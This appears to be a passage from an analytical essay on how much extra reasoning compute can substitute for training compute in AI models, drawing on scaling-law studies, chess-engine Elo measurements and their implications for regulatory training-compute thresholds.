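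Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models to see whether small ones stop improving as they are trained on more text. Their smallest model (150 million parameters) was still getting better at 10,000 tokens per parameter. But laws fitted to ordinary training runs overestimated how much the extra text would help, so overtraining may save less than these calculations suggest.

### Choosing size, text and samples together

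Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, combine overtraining with repeated sampling. Their Train-to-Test scaling laws add a term for the number of samples k:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L is the average of −log(pass@k) over the questions in a task. The developer has a training budget, 6ND, and a separate inference budget per token, 2Nk. A model half the size can therefore train on twice as much text and draw twice as many samples.

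Roberts and colleagues fitted this law to 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters, tested on eight simple tasks. The best models were much smaller than under the Chinchilla rule and were trained on far more text. Under a second law, which predicts coverage directly from the spread of success rates across questions, the best models were even more overtrained.

One of the tasks is LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. With the same two budgets, the best overtrained model and the best Chinchilla-style model compare as follows:

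| | Overtrained | Chinchilla-style |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 37 million | 455 million |
| Training tokens per parameter | about 3,100 | about 21 |
| Samples per question | about 27 | about 2 |
| Coverage | 49.9% | 27.3% |

The overtrained models performed best on all eight tasks. They still did better after fine-tuning on the three tasks that had training data, though the best amount of overtraining was then somewhat lower.

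Measuring coverage makes the small model look better here, because any right word among its 27 guesses counts as a success. If the developer had needed a single answer, the small model would have lost most of the benefit of its extra samples.

Jones's equal-performance curves for Hex are straight, but those of the Train-to-Test law bend into an L because the law adds separate terms for model size, training text and samples. Under this law, more samples can't make up for a model that is too small beyond a certain point. The law probably exaggerates this limit, because if a model has any chance of solving each question, its true −log(pass@k) approaches zero as samples increase, whereas the formula can't go below a floor set by the model's size and training text.

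The largest training budget in these experiments was 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations, but Roberts and colleagues extend their recommendations to 10²⁵, about 400,000 times more. Both laws overestimated the performance of held-out overtrained models, by 2.8% and 8.4% on average. Those errors are small, but the held-out models were no larger than the ones used for fitting, so this test provides little evidence about whether a frontier developer should overtrain as heavily.

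## What exchange rate do reasoning models show?

In most of these comparisons, the small model used its extra compute to write more answers. Reasoning models mainly use it to write one longer answer, and there are far fewer measurements of how much training the extra length can replace.

### One model at many stages of training

The experiment closest to Jones's is in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025). It used OLMo-2, an open language model, instead of Hex agents. OLMo-2's developers published copies of the model (checkpoints) from many stages of pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. These checkpoints had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so they weren't reasoning models, but a suitable prompt could make them reconsider an answer.

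For the test, another language model wrote wrong solutions to 1,209 school word problems, with small slips in arithmetic or logic, which gave 8,223 test items. Each checkpoint read a problem and a flawed solution followed by "Wait," and succeeded if its continuation still reached the right answer.

To study the trade-off, Essential AI used the checkpoints with 32 billion parameters and added a second "Wait," to give the weaker ones a better chance of catching up. For several target numbers of correct answers, the researchers plotted how much compute each checkpoint needed. As in Hex, checkpoints with more training needed less thinking.

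All of these checkpoints are the same size, so counting words gives the same exchange rate as counting operations. But the paper doesn't state a slope, and the data would hardly support one, because two prompts to reconsider cover a much shorter range than Jones's factor of 512 and the plot leaves out one checkpoint as an outlier. The experiment supports the direction of the trade found in Hex but doesn't establish the rate.

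It also shows that training and thinking partly depend on each other. Across 40 checkpoints of three sizes, those with more training were more likely to point out the mistake after "Wait,", while the share of mistakes they corrected silently showed no trend. When a checkpoint did point out the mistake, it was about as accurate as when the prompt said "Wait, I made a mistake". A checkpoint with little training therefore gains less from the extra thinking meant to replace training.

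All of these mistakes were planted. Essential AI also tested whether the checkpoints could correct their own wrong answers, and there the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of training compute fell from 0.84 to 0.32. (This second test was harder by design, because it kept only problems that every checkpoint of a given size had got wrong.)

### Ten times the training on GPQA Diamond

Ruiloba Portilla gives a number for the exchange rate, based on test results and token counts from the company Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The analysis was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence.

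Ruiloba Portilla sorted the models into bands of training compute and tokens written, then averaged the ten best scores in each combination. The rate of 1.16 calculated earlier comes from GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁵ operations reached 70% with 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. At the post's rate of 1.4, the models with less training would have needed 2.8 million.

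These token counts are totals for the whole 198-question test, so the group with less training used at most about 8,100 tokens per question and the other group at most about 560. A 560-token answer is roughly a page of text, so many of the models in the second group were probably not using long reasoning. If so, part of the apparent effect of thinking longer comes from having been trained to reason.

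The tenfold difference in training compute between the groups is also approximate. Each compute band is half an order of magnitude wide, so the true difference could be anywhere from 3-fold to 32-fold. This uncertainty alone allows exchange rates from 0.8 to 2.3.

To convert 1.16 into a rate in operations, we have to guess how the better trained models used their extra compute:

| Use of ten times more training compute | Operations per token | Rate in operations |
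|---|---|---|
| All on more text | Same | 1.16 |
| Divided as in the two gpt-oss models | 1.4× | 1.0 |
| Divided evenly between size and text | 3.2× | 0.66 |
| All on more parameters | 10× | 0.16 |

The Chinchilla rule divides growth in training compute roughly evenly between model size and training data. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, however, models have been shrinking relative to that rule by about 42% a year, so operations per token have probably grown more slowly than the rule implies. An exchange rate of about 0.7 to 1 seems most likely. Attention would raise the rate only slightly, since it adds perhaps 15% to the compute for an 8,000-token answer.

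So the match between 1.16 here and 1.18 in Hex is partly a coincidence of units. Measured in operations, the rate is probably a little lower, which means that replacing training takes slightly less thinking compute than in Hex. But the models also differ in age, and the small models that reach 70% by reasoning at length are likely to be recent, with better training methods. This makes thinking look like a better substitute for training than it would be within one model family.

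A second test in the same analysis, on reasoning over long documents, gives a similar result. Models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations needed about ten times as many tokens as those trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, which is an exchange rate of about 1 when measured in tokens.

### Do the scores level off?

On the four tests in the main analysis, average scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off. Ruiloba Portilla found this pattern for models released in each half-year, and that models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that thinking can replace only a limited amount of training.

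That may be right, but a plateau in data like these doesn't prove it, because different models supply the scores at each token count. Some models write a great deal and still do badly. *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of how efficiently models reason, has a striking pair from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 116,200 | 21.5% |
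| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 17 billion | 26,200 | 67.5% |

A chart that sorts models by tokens used would put the weaker model far to the right. If enough models like it are in the highest token band, average performance stops rising there, even if every model would still benefit from thinking longer.

In this pair, more thinking compute also failed to make up for less training compute. By the 2N rule, the small model used 2.3 times as many operations per answer and still scored 46 points lower. It might do better if it used that compute to sample several shorter answers, for example, instead of writing one long one.

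OpenAI's two gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison, because each has adjustable reasoning effort. Ruiloba Portilla compared both at low and high effort on a range of benchmarks. Suppose that a tenfold increase in training compute adds α points to a score and a tenfold increase in tokens adds β. Giving up one order of magnitude of training compute loses α points, and winning them back takes α/β orders of magnitude of tokens. The exchange rate is therefore

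rate = α / β

On SciCode, a set of programming problems from scientific research, β was 5.15 times larger for the larger model, so a single exchange rate can't describe the trade between the two models. For a given α, the rate is about five times higher when we calculate it from the smaller model's β, which is the relevant value when a small model has to catch up.

On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more from extra tokens. The larger model tended to gain more on benchmarks that Epoch AI rates as harder, although its advantage didn't follow the difficulty ranking exactly. Snell and colleagues found the same pattern with non-reasoning models. At one point the post concludes that thinking replaces training best on harder tasks, but its slopes imply the opposite.

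Each slope comes from only two points, so the ratio of 5.15 could be far off. Even so, a single rate seems unlikely to fit both benchmarks.

### Reinforcement learning as a separate budget

A Hex agent learns everything from self-play, but a reasoning model goes through pretraining and then reinforcement learning, so thinking might replace two kinds of training compute.

When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published a two-panel chart of the model's accuracy on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. One panel plots accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used for thinking. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but the scales are logarithmic and each appears to cover a factor of about 100.

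Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) found that a hundred times more compute for thinking raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is about half the first, so at that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

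The chart itself gives a slightly smaller figure, since at 33 points per hundredfold increase, a 60-point gain would take a factor of about 4,300. In a later OpenAI chart, accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning across o1 and its successor o3. At that slope, a 60-point gain would take a factor of about 7,400. The exchange rate is between 0.50 and 0.55 in all three cases, so about three times more thinking can replace ten times more reinforcement learning.

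Ord checked this against other OpenAI models. On several tests, o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1. The o3 model also needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5, but this comparison is weak support because OpenAI hasn't said how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received.

o1's gain from thinking is not unusual. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, reports results for the much newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Raising the model's effort setting from 25 to 100 increased its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens. That is about 23 points per tenfold increase, compared with 30 for o1 on AIME.

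### The rate depends on what counts as training

A rate of 0.5 makes thinking seem a far better substitute for training than it is in Hex because the rate counts only reinforcement learning, which was initially a tiny part of total training compute. In Ord's illustration, reinforcement learning brings total training compute to 1.01 times pretraining compute for o1 and 1.1 times for o3. The tenfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore raised total training compute by only 9%.

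Suppose that ten times more reinforcement learning is always worth half an order of magnitude of thinking. The rate measured against all training compute then depends on how large the reinforcement learning budget already was:

| Reinforcement learning before the increase, relative to pretraining | Increase in total training compute | Rate against total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09× | 13.5 |
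| 10% | 1.8× | 1.9 |
| 100% | 5.5× | 0.68 |
| Far above 100% | 10× | 0.5 |

In the first row, matching a 9% larger training budget takes three times as much thinking for every answer, so training is a far better use of compute. By the last row, the same improvement needs ten times the training budget. A chart from xAI suggests that its model Grok 4 had reached equal budgets in July 2025. Ord estimated in October that other leading developers were close to doing the same.

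It's also misleading to treat reinforcement learning and thinking as independent. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its presumed base model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ord estimated what the reasoning model would score if it wrote only as much as the base model, and attributed the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning:

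| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points |

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI credited about half the gain to each. Ord's estimate differs because the reasoning model, even with its thinking mode off, writes about twice as much as the base model, and the earlier analysis did not adjust for this.

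Reinforcement learning therefore did little to raise the score at a fixed reasoning length. On MATH, its main effect was to let the model benefit from reasoning up to 30 times as long, which extends the range over which thinking compute can replace training compute. A hundred times more thinking can match the effect of 10,000 times more reinforcement learning only if the model has already had enough reinforcement learning to use the extra thinking.

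### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI agreed in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that thinking is often the more efficient use of compute on tasks a model can already solve. But some tasks require more reinforcement learning before a model can solve them with any amount of thinking, so there is no exchange rate for those tasks.

Epoch AI was more sceptical about the factor of 10,000, which comes from a few points on charts without numbers on their axes. Better training methods could also change the slope. In one experiment on reinforcement learning, an improved algorithm had more than twice the slope of a standard one. The experiment was much smaller than OpenAI's training runs, so we can't infer the slope for frontier models from it. If their slope doubled, the exchange rate would rise from 0.5 to 1, and matching a hundred times more thinking would take only a hundred times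 more reinforcement learning.

OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the budget. This is a good objection to extrapolating from o1 and o3. It doesn't affect Ord's reading of the charts, but it means the slope describes those models rather than reinforcement learning in general.

Epoch AI also pointed out that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance keeps falling. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token was more expensive, so the cost fell only by a factor of about three in those eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the overall trend is a fall by a factor of 5 to 10 per year.

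This makes an exchange rate harder to measure, because the equal-performance curves shift as methods improve. Two models released a year apart may lie on different curves, in which case a line between them reflects both the compute trade-off and a year of better methods. This problem affects Ruiloba Portilla's comparison far more than Jones's, since Jones trained every agent with the same algorithm.

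### How the Hex result became a rule for language models

Ord also wrote the essay that Forethought published in February 2025, which used Jones's result to make a general rule:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

The essay cites Jones along with Villalobos and Atkinson for its range of 0.5 to 1. A coefficient of 0.7, near the middle of that range, corresponds to an exchange rate of 1/0.7, or 1.43. Jones's rate would give a coefficient of 0.85.

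In October 2025, Ord credited Jones and Epoch AI with a different version, in which a thousand times more inference matches a hundred times more training, which implies a rate of 1.5. This is a reasonable summary of Villalobos and Atkinson, whose rule of thumb implies rates between 1 and 2, but not of Jones, whose rate implies that 225 times more inference is enough to match a hundred times more training.

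The difference matters because Ord combined this figure with the one from the o1 chart. Each early generation of GPT models used about a hundred times the pretraining compute of the one before. If that increase is equivalent to a thousand times more thinking, and reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking, then matching one generation's gain takes 1,000², or a million, times more reinforcement learning. Using Jones's figure of 225 instead of 1,000 reduces this to about 50,000 times more. Using both Jones's figure and the doubled slope in Epoch AI's example reduces it to 225 times more.

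Ord used the factor of a million to argue that reinforcement learning could no longer deliver a jump of that size. His conclusion still holds if the factor is 50,000, because nobody could afford such an increase once reinforcement learning dominates the training budget, but it would be much less secure if the factor is 225. Some of the uncertainty comes from applying a rate measured in a board game to language models, but more of it comes from the slope of reinforcement learning.

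*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) is a revised version of the Forethought essay. It drops the 0.7 formula and cites only Villalobos and Atkinson for the trade-off. Its new claim is closer to what the evidence supports. It says that ten times more inference "can" improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining, and that the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

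### What the rule implies for compute thresholds

Several laws use training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act places additional requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶, as did a now-rescinded US executive order. MIRI's proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴.

If thinking can replace training, a model below a training-compute threshold could perform like one above it. Ord's example is a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that uses 10,000 times more inference. By the 0.7 rule, the extra inference has the same effect as 2.8 orders of magnitude more training compute. Ord rounds the result to the level of a model trained with 10²⁷ operations.

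That much thinking would take far too much compute to use on every question, but someone with a few important tasks could use it only for those. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations has about 90 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, a 1,000-token answer takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, and an answer with 10,000 times more thinking takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁸. A training run of 10²⁷ operations uses as much compute as more than 500 million of these longer answers.

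The usual reply, which Ord and Ruiloba Portilla both make, is that thinking stops helping long before it has multiplied 10,000 times. How much this protects a threshold depends on where the plateau is:

| Useful extra thinking | Equivalent training compute at 0.7 | Equivalent training compute at the Hex rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 5 × 10²⁴ | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| 100× | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 10,000× | 6 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |

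All rows start from a model trained with 10²⁴ operations. A plateau after a factor of 100 would keep this model below California's threshold but not the European one. The reply therefore counters Ord's most dramatic example, but smaller evasions remain possible. The last row also extends the Hex rate far beyond Jones's factor of 512.

Plateaus may also be shifting to longer reasoning lengths. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes models that stop improving at about the longest reasoning they used in training from models that continue beyond it. Early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 seem to have stopped improving at about that length, whereas some recent models keep improving well past it. If this is right, the plateaus in older data result partly from how developers trained those models.

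In tests of recent models by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported in *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of cybersecurity tasks needed at least 10 million tokens to solve, and the latest models still improved beyond 100 million. Newer models also gained more from extra compute than older ones. AISI doesn't relate these gains to training compute, so they don't give an exchange rate, but they make it risky to base a law on a plateau from 2025.

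Training compute thresholds still have some use. Models with more training can think for longer too, so the most capable systems will probably still be among those with the most training compute. Ord suggests testing models with large inference budgets, and the code of practice for the EU's AI Act already requires developers to take inference compute into account. Another option is a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, although that would make the rules more complicated.

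Better training methods have also weakened the 10²⁶ threshold, independently of longer thinking. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less training compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and says the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). By the 0.7 rule, lowering a threshold tenfold offsets about a 27-fold increase in thinking compute.

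### The rates side by side

The table below lists the exchange rates so far. Training compute is in operations unless the table says otherwise, and the unit listed is for test-time compute.

| Source | Domain | Unit | Rate | Range tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 9×9 Hex | Operations | 1.18 | 512× search |
| Silver and colleagues (rough bound) | Go | Network evaluations | Below 2 | 800× search, 27× training |
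| Villalobos and Atkinson | Tasks with cheap checking | Operations | 2 on average | 1,000,000× inference, 1,000× training |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Tasks with costly checking | Operations | 1.45 | 28× inference, 10× training |
| Brown and colleagues | MATH, GSM8K and formal proofs | Operations | Negative | 9× training |
| Brown and colleagues | Programming contests | Operations | Positive, no figure | 9× training |
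| Snell and colleagues | MATH, easiest problems | Operations | Below about 0.05 | 14× parameters |
| Snell and colleagues | MATH, hardest problems | Operations | Above 1.1, if there is one | 14× parameters |
| Liu and colleagues | MATH-500 | Operations | At most −0.06 to 1.3, depending on the verifier | 9× to 225× training |
| Sardana and colleagues | Predicting text | Operations per token | 3.1 on average, about 1.3 at the cheapest point | 1.29× training |
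| *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* | Word problems with planted mistakes | Words | Positive, no figure | Two prompts to reconsider |
| Ruiloba Portilla | GPQA Diamond | Tokens | 1.16 | 14× tokens, about 10× training |
| Ruiloba Portilla (converted) | GPQA Diamond | Operations | About 0.7 to 1 | Same data |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Reasoning over long documents | Tokens | About 1 | About 10× tokens and training |
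| Ord | AIME, reinforcement learning only | Inference compute | About 0.5 | 100× inference, up to 10,000× reinforcement learning |
| Forethought | General rule of thumb | Inference compute | 1.43 | Not a measurement |

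## Do returns per doubling of thinking shrink as they do with chess search?

An exchange rate stays constant only if each doubling of thinking compute replaces the same amount of training. If later doublings help half as much, replacing a given amount of training takes twice as many, and the exchange rate doubles. Chess has a long record of measurements of how much each doubling helps, because anyone with a home computer can run an engine against a copy of itself with twice as much time.

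### Strong chess engines gain less from each doubling

In October 2021, the chess site rebel13.nl published the results of 35,750 games between engines with different amounts of time, from one to sixteen seconds per move. Komodo Dragon 2.5 gained 55, 47, 44 and 34 Elo from four successive doublings. Stockfish 14 gained 37, 35, 15 and 27, so its gains also shrank overall, but less smoothly.

The site then tested nine more engines. This selection uses only matches between neighbouring time settings, so the Stockfish 14 figures differ slightly from those above:

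| Engine | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 s | 2 to 4 s | 4 to 8 s | 8 to 16 s | Draws, first and last match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | +38 | +35 | +15 | +24 | 84%, 89% |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | +88 | +81 | +74 | +54 | 65%, 76% |
| Clover 2.4 | 3200 | +112 | +98 | +87 | +64 | 58%, 69% |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | +121 | +114 | +124 | +112 | 39%, 44% |

Fruit, about 1,000 points weaker than Stockfish 14, gained nearly the same amount each time its thinking time doubled. Diminishing returns seem to depend on how well the engine already plays, not just on the number of doublings.

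*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a forum post, tests Stockfish 8 over a much wider range, halving its search twelve times from 17.5 million nodes per move to about 4,300. Starting from the smallest search, the first six doublings added 1,127 Elo, which averages 188 each, and the last six added 272, which averages 45 each. The gains from individual doublings fluctuate a good deal. The last doubling added 14 Elo, but this comes from only 100 games, too few to distinguish it from zero.

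Chess forums often repeat that doubling an engine's thinking is worth 70 Elo. In the comments on the post, its author calls this "forum wisdom" and adds data for another engine, Houdini 3. Houdini 3's gains per doubling fell below 70 Elo above 4 million nodes per move, while Stockfish 8's did so at around 1 million. The 70 Elo rule therefore fits only part of the curve, and that part differs between engines.

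### How far ahead does a doubling look?

Chess players also measure search in plies, where one ply is a move by one side. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so searching every line one ply deeper takes about 35 times as many nodes. Alpha-beta pruning, the standard way to skip moves that can't affect the final choice, reduces this factor to about 6 at best (the square root of 35). At a factor of 6, doubling the nodes deepens the search by log 2 / log 6, or about 0.4 of a ply, so the gain per ply is about 2.6 times the gain per doubling.

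Modern engines drop unpromising moves early and follow forcing ones far beyond the stated depth, so they no longer search in full plies. On rebel13.nl's lists, Stockfish 14's average reported depth is 28.6 on one processor core and 37.1 on twenty. If both had the same time, twenty cores supplied at most 4.3 doublings of compute, so each doubling added about two plies to the reported depth. In the forum thread *Doubling of time control*, Laskos calls this depth "pretty meaningless" because engines now search unevenly. Nodes or time are therefore better units than plies for comparing engines with language models.

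### Draws hide part of the gain

Most games between top engines end in draws, which count as half a point. An engine that wins 10% of its games and draws the rest scores 55%, a lead of only 35 Elo. Ratings therefore bunch together as play approaches perfection.

The Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics* gives enough detail to see how much this matters. It reports an experiment by Andreas Strangmüller, who doubled the time of Komodo 9.3 eight times and played 3,000 games after each doubling. The last column below leaves out the draws and calculates the gain as 400 × log₁₀ (wins / losses):

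| Starting time on the clock | Elo gain | Draws | Elo gain without draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 s | 144 | 49% | 355 |
| 20 to 40 s | 133 | 54% | 376 |
| 40 to 80 s | 112 | 58% | 333 |
| 80 to 160 s | 101 | 63% | 352 |
| 160 to 320 s | 93 | 65% | 344 |
| 320 to 640 s | 73 | 70% | 304 |
| 640 to 1,280 s | 59 | 73% | 253 |
| 1,280 to 2,560 s | 51 | 77% | 254 |

Komodo's gain per doubling falls by 65% when draws are counted. Without draws, it stays roughly level for five doublings and then drops, ending 28% lower. Draws therefore explain most of the decline.

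Draws explain even more of the decline in a weaker engine, Gaviota. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Muller, Laskos and JayRod discuss data from Adam Hair, who doubled Gaviota's search at many settings between 2,000 and 128,000 nodes per move. The gain per doubling fell from 194 to 124 Elo with draws included, but only from 265 to 245 without them.

Leaving out draws also discards information, since a much better player would have won some of those games. Muller suggests starting from positions that are almost won or lost, where even a slight advantage should decide the game. Laskos later withdrew his general statements about Elo per doubling, because the gain depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating formula treats draws.

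Search in Jones's Hex experiment was worth a steady 130 Elo or so per doubling, while a forum post, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* (2026), puts the gain for today's best chess engines at almost zero. One reason for the difference may be that Hex has no draws. The post has no data for its figure, but it sensibly suggests that engines would gain more from extra speed if chess had no draws or a longer board.

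It is also hard to predict where the gains will end. One contributor to the thread with Laskos fitted an S-shaped curve to the Komodo results. The curve predicted gains of 33, 20, 11 and 7 Elo from the next four doublings and a ceiling 863 Elo above the 10-second version. But every S-shaped curve has a ceiling, so a good fit can't show that the gains have one.

### Putting accuracy on the Elo scale

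Language benchmarks report percentages of correct answers. We can compare these with chess by treating every problem as an opponent of fixed strength, which the model beats by solving it. An accuracy of p then corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), and

Elo gain = 400 × log₁₀ (new odds / old odds)

OpenAI's o1 raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more thinking. Its odds of a correct answer rose from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, or about 480 Elo. A factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, so each doubling added about 72 Elo on average. Komodo 9.3 gained about the same from its sixth doubling, and Hex agents gained nearly twice as much per doubling.

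Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so gains in percentage points eventually shrink even if every doubling of thinking adds the same Elo. A model that starts at 57% and gains 72 Elo per doubling would reach 67%, 75%, 82%, 87% and 91%. The steps shrink from ten points to four, although the odds of a correct answer keep improving at the same rate. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (2026) models accuracy at different reasoning lengths with curves that level off, and finds that accuracy levels off much earlier on school word problems (GSM8K) than on competition mathematics. Such curves are compatible with a steady gain in Elo, at least until accuracy settles below the maximum possible score.

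The conversion also assumes that all problems are equally difficult. Suppose that half of a test is 400 Elo easier than the model's level and the other half 400 harder. The model solves 91% of the easy half and 9% of the hard half, so its score is 50%. Now let it improve by 400 Elo twice:

| True improvement | Easy half | Hard half | Score | Apparent gain from the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
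| 0 | 91% | 9% | 50% | |
| 400 | 99% | 50% | 75% | 186 Elo |
| 800 | 99.9% | 91% | 95% | 341 Elo |

Each step is really worth 400 Elo, but the first looks less than half that size, and the second makes returns seem to accelerate. Adding a third group of still harder problems could flatten the curve again. A fall in the converted gain may therefore come from a gap in difficulty between the problems.

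Guessing and faulty questions also distort the figures. Epoch AI corrects for both by rescaling scores so that random guessing counts as 0% and the highest score possible on a faulty test counts as 100%. It estimates that 43% of the questions in the three easier tiers of FrontierMath's first version had errors, which would make a raw score of 50% there equivalent to 88%. Much smaller error rates matter near the top of the scale. If 5% of a test's answer keys are wrong, an improvement from 90% to 94% is a gain of 96 Elo using raw scores and 287 using rescaled ones.

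Equal Elo gains also don't mean equal gains in skill. An extra 72 Elo multiplies the odds of success by 1.5 in both chess and mathematics, but a chess opponent and an AIME problem are not otherwise comparable. Even within chess, rebel13.nl calls its ratings "imaginary" because they come from engines playing themselves.

### Gains at different effort settings

Adjustable reasoning effort lets testers measure the same model at different amounts of thinking. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are sets of puzzles in which a model has to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. Posts in ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* give scores and costs per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Dubach, in *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs*, gives them for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. On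 the Elo scale, the gains are:

| Model and test | Change in effort | Score | Cost | Elo per doubling of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, ARC-AGI-1 | Low to medium | 88.0% to 91.5% | 1.36× | 151 |
| | Medium to high | 91.5% to 92.0% | 1.14× | 60 |
| | High to max | 92.0% to 92.5% | 2.24× | 10 |
| Opus 4.8, ARC-AGI-2 | Low to medium | 62.2% to 71.7% | 1.42× | 147 |
| | Medium to high | 71.7% to 72.1% | 1.15× | 18 |
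| GPT-5.6 Sol, index | Low to medium | 51 to 56 | 1.61× | 51 |
| | Medium to high | 56 to 57 | 1.48× | 12 |
| | High to xhigh | 57 to 59 | 1.47× | 26 |
| | Xhigh to max | 59 to 61 | 1.51× | 24 |

Returns fall sharply for Opus 4.8. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the first step brings the largest gain, but the later steps show no clear trend, especially since scores are rounded to whole numbers and a one-point gain could be anything from zero to two points. The index also averages different kinds of score, so it only roughly approximates a percentage of problems solved.

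The costs include reading the question, which takes the same compute at every setting. Thinking therefore grows by a larger factor than cost, particularly at low effort, so measuring gains per doubling of cost exaggerates the early gains. This can't explain the whole decline for Opus 4.8. Even if $0.40 of the cost of each ARC-AGI-1 task were fixed (the total at low effort was $0.67), the gains per doubling of thinking would still fall from 73 to 35 to 8 Elo.

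Opus 4.8 levelled off on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 well before it ran out of solvable puzzles. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that a later Anthropic model, at maximum effort, scored 97.5% on the first test and 90.4% on the second. The puzzles Opus 4.8 failed may have been far harder for it than the rest, but more training or better methods helped where longer thinking had not.

Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both high and maximum effort. The test, the model or both could have reached a ceiling, and no comparison with a weaker model can show which. On ARC-AGI-2, Opus 5 still gained about 38 Elo from high to maximum effort.

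ARC Prize describes levelling off as the typical pattern in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. In the third version of the test, the model acts in unfamiliar interactive environments instead of answering a puzzle, and the meaning of a doubling becomes less clear. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* tested the model with two harnesses (the software that connects it to an environment). One carried forward only the notes that the model chose to keep, and the other preserved its earlier reasoning:

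| Effort | Score with notes only | Cost | Score with earlier reasoning kept | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With notes only, each step up in effort from low to maximum adds less Elo than the one before (189, 114, 32 and 25). But maximum effort was the cheapest setting, presumably because a model that thinks more before acting wastes fewer actions. From medium effort upwards, the model gets better while costing less, so these gains can't be expressed per doubling of total compute.

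The model scored above 62.7% with the other harness, so neither the test nor the model set that limit. That harness keeps the earlier reasoning, which raised the score far more than any increase in effort did. With it, the test leaves too little room for improvement to measure returns to thinking.

Extra effort can still change the order of the best models. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 highest at its max and xhigh settings, but places GPT-6.2 Astra at max above Fable 5.2 at high.

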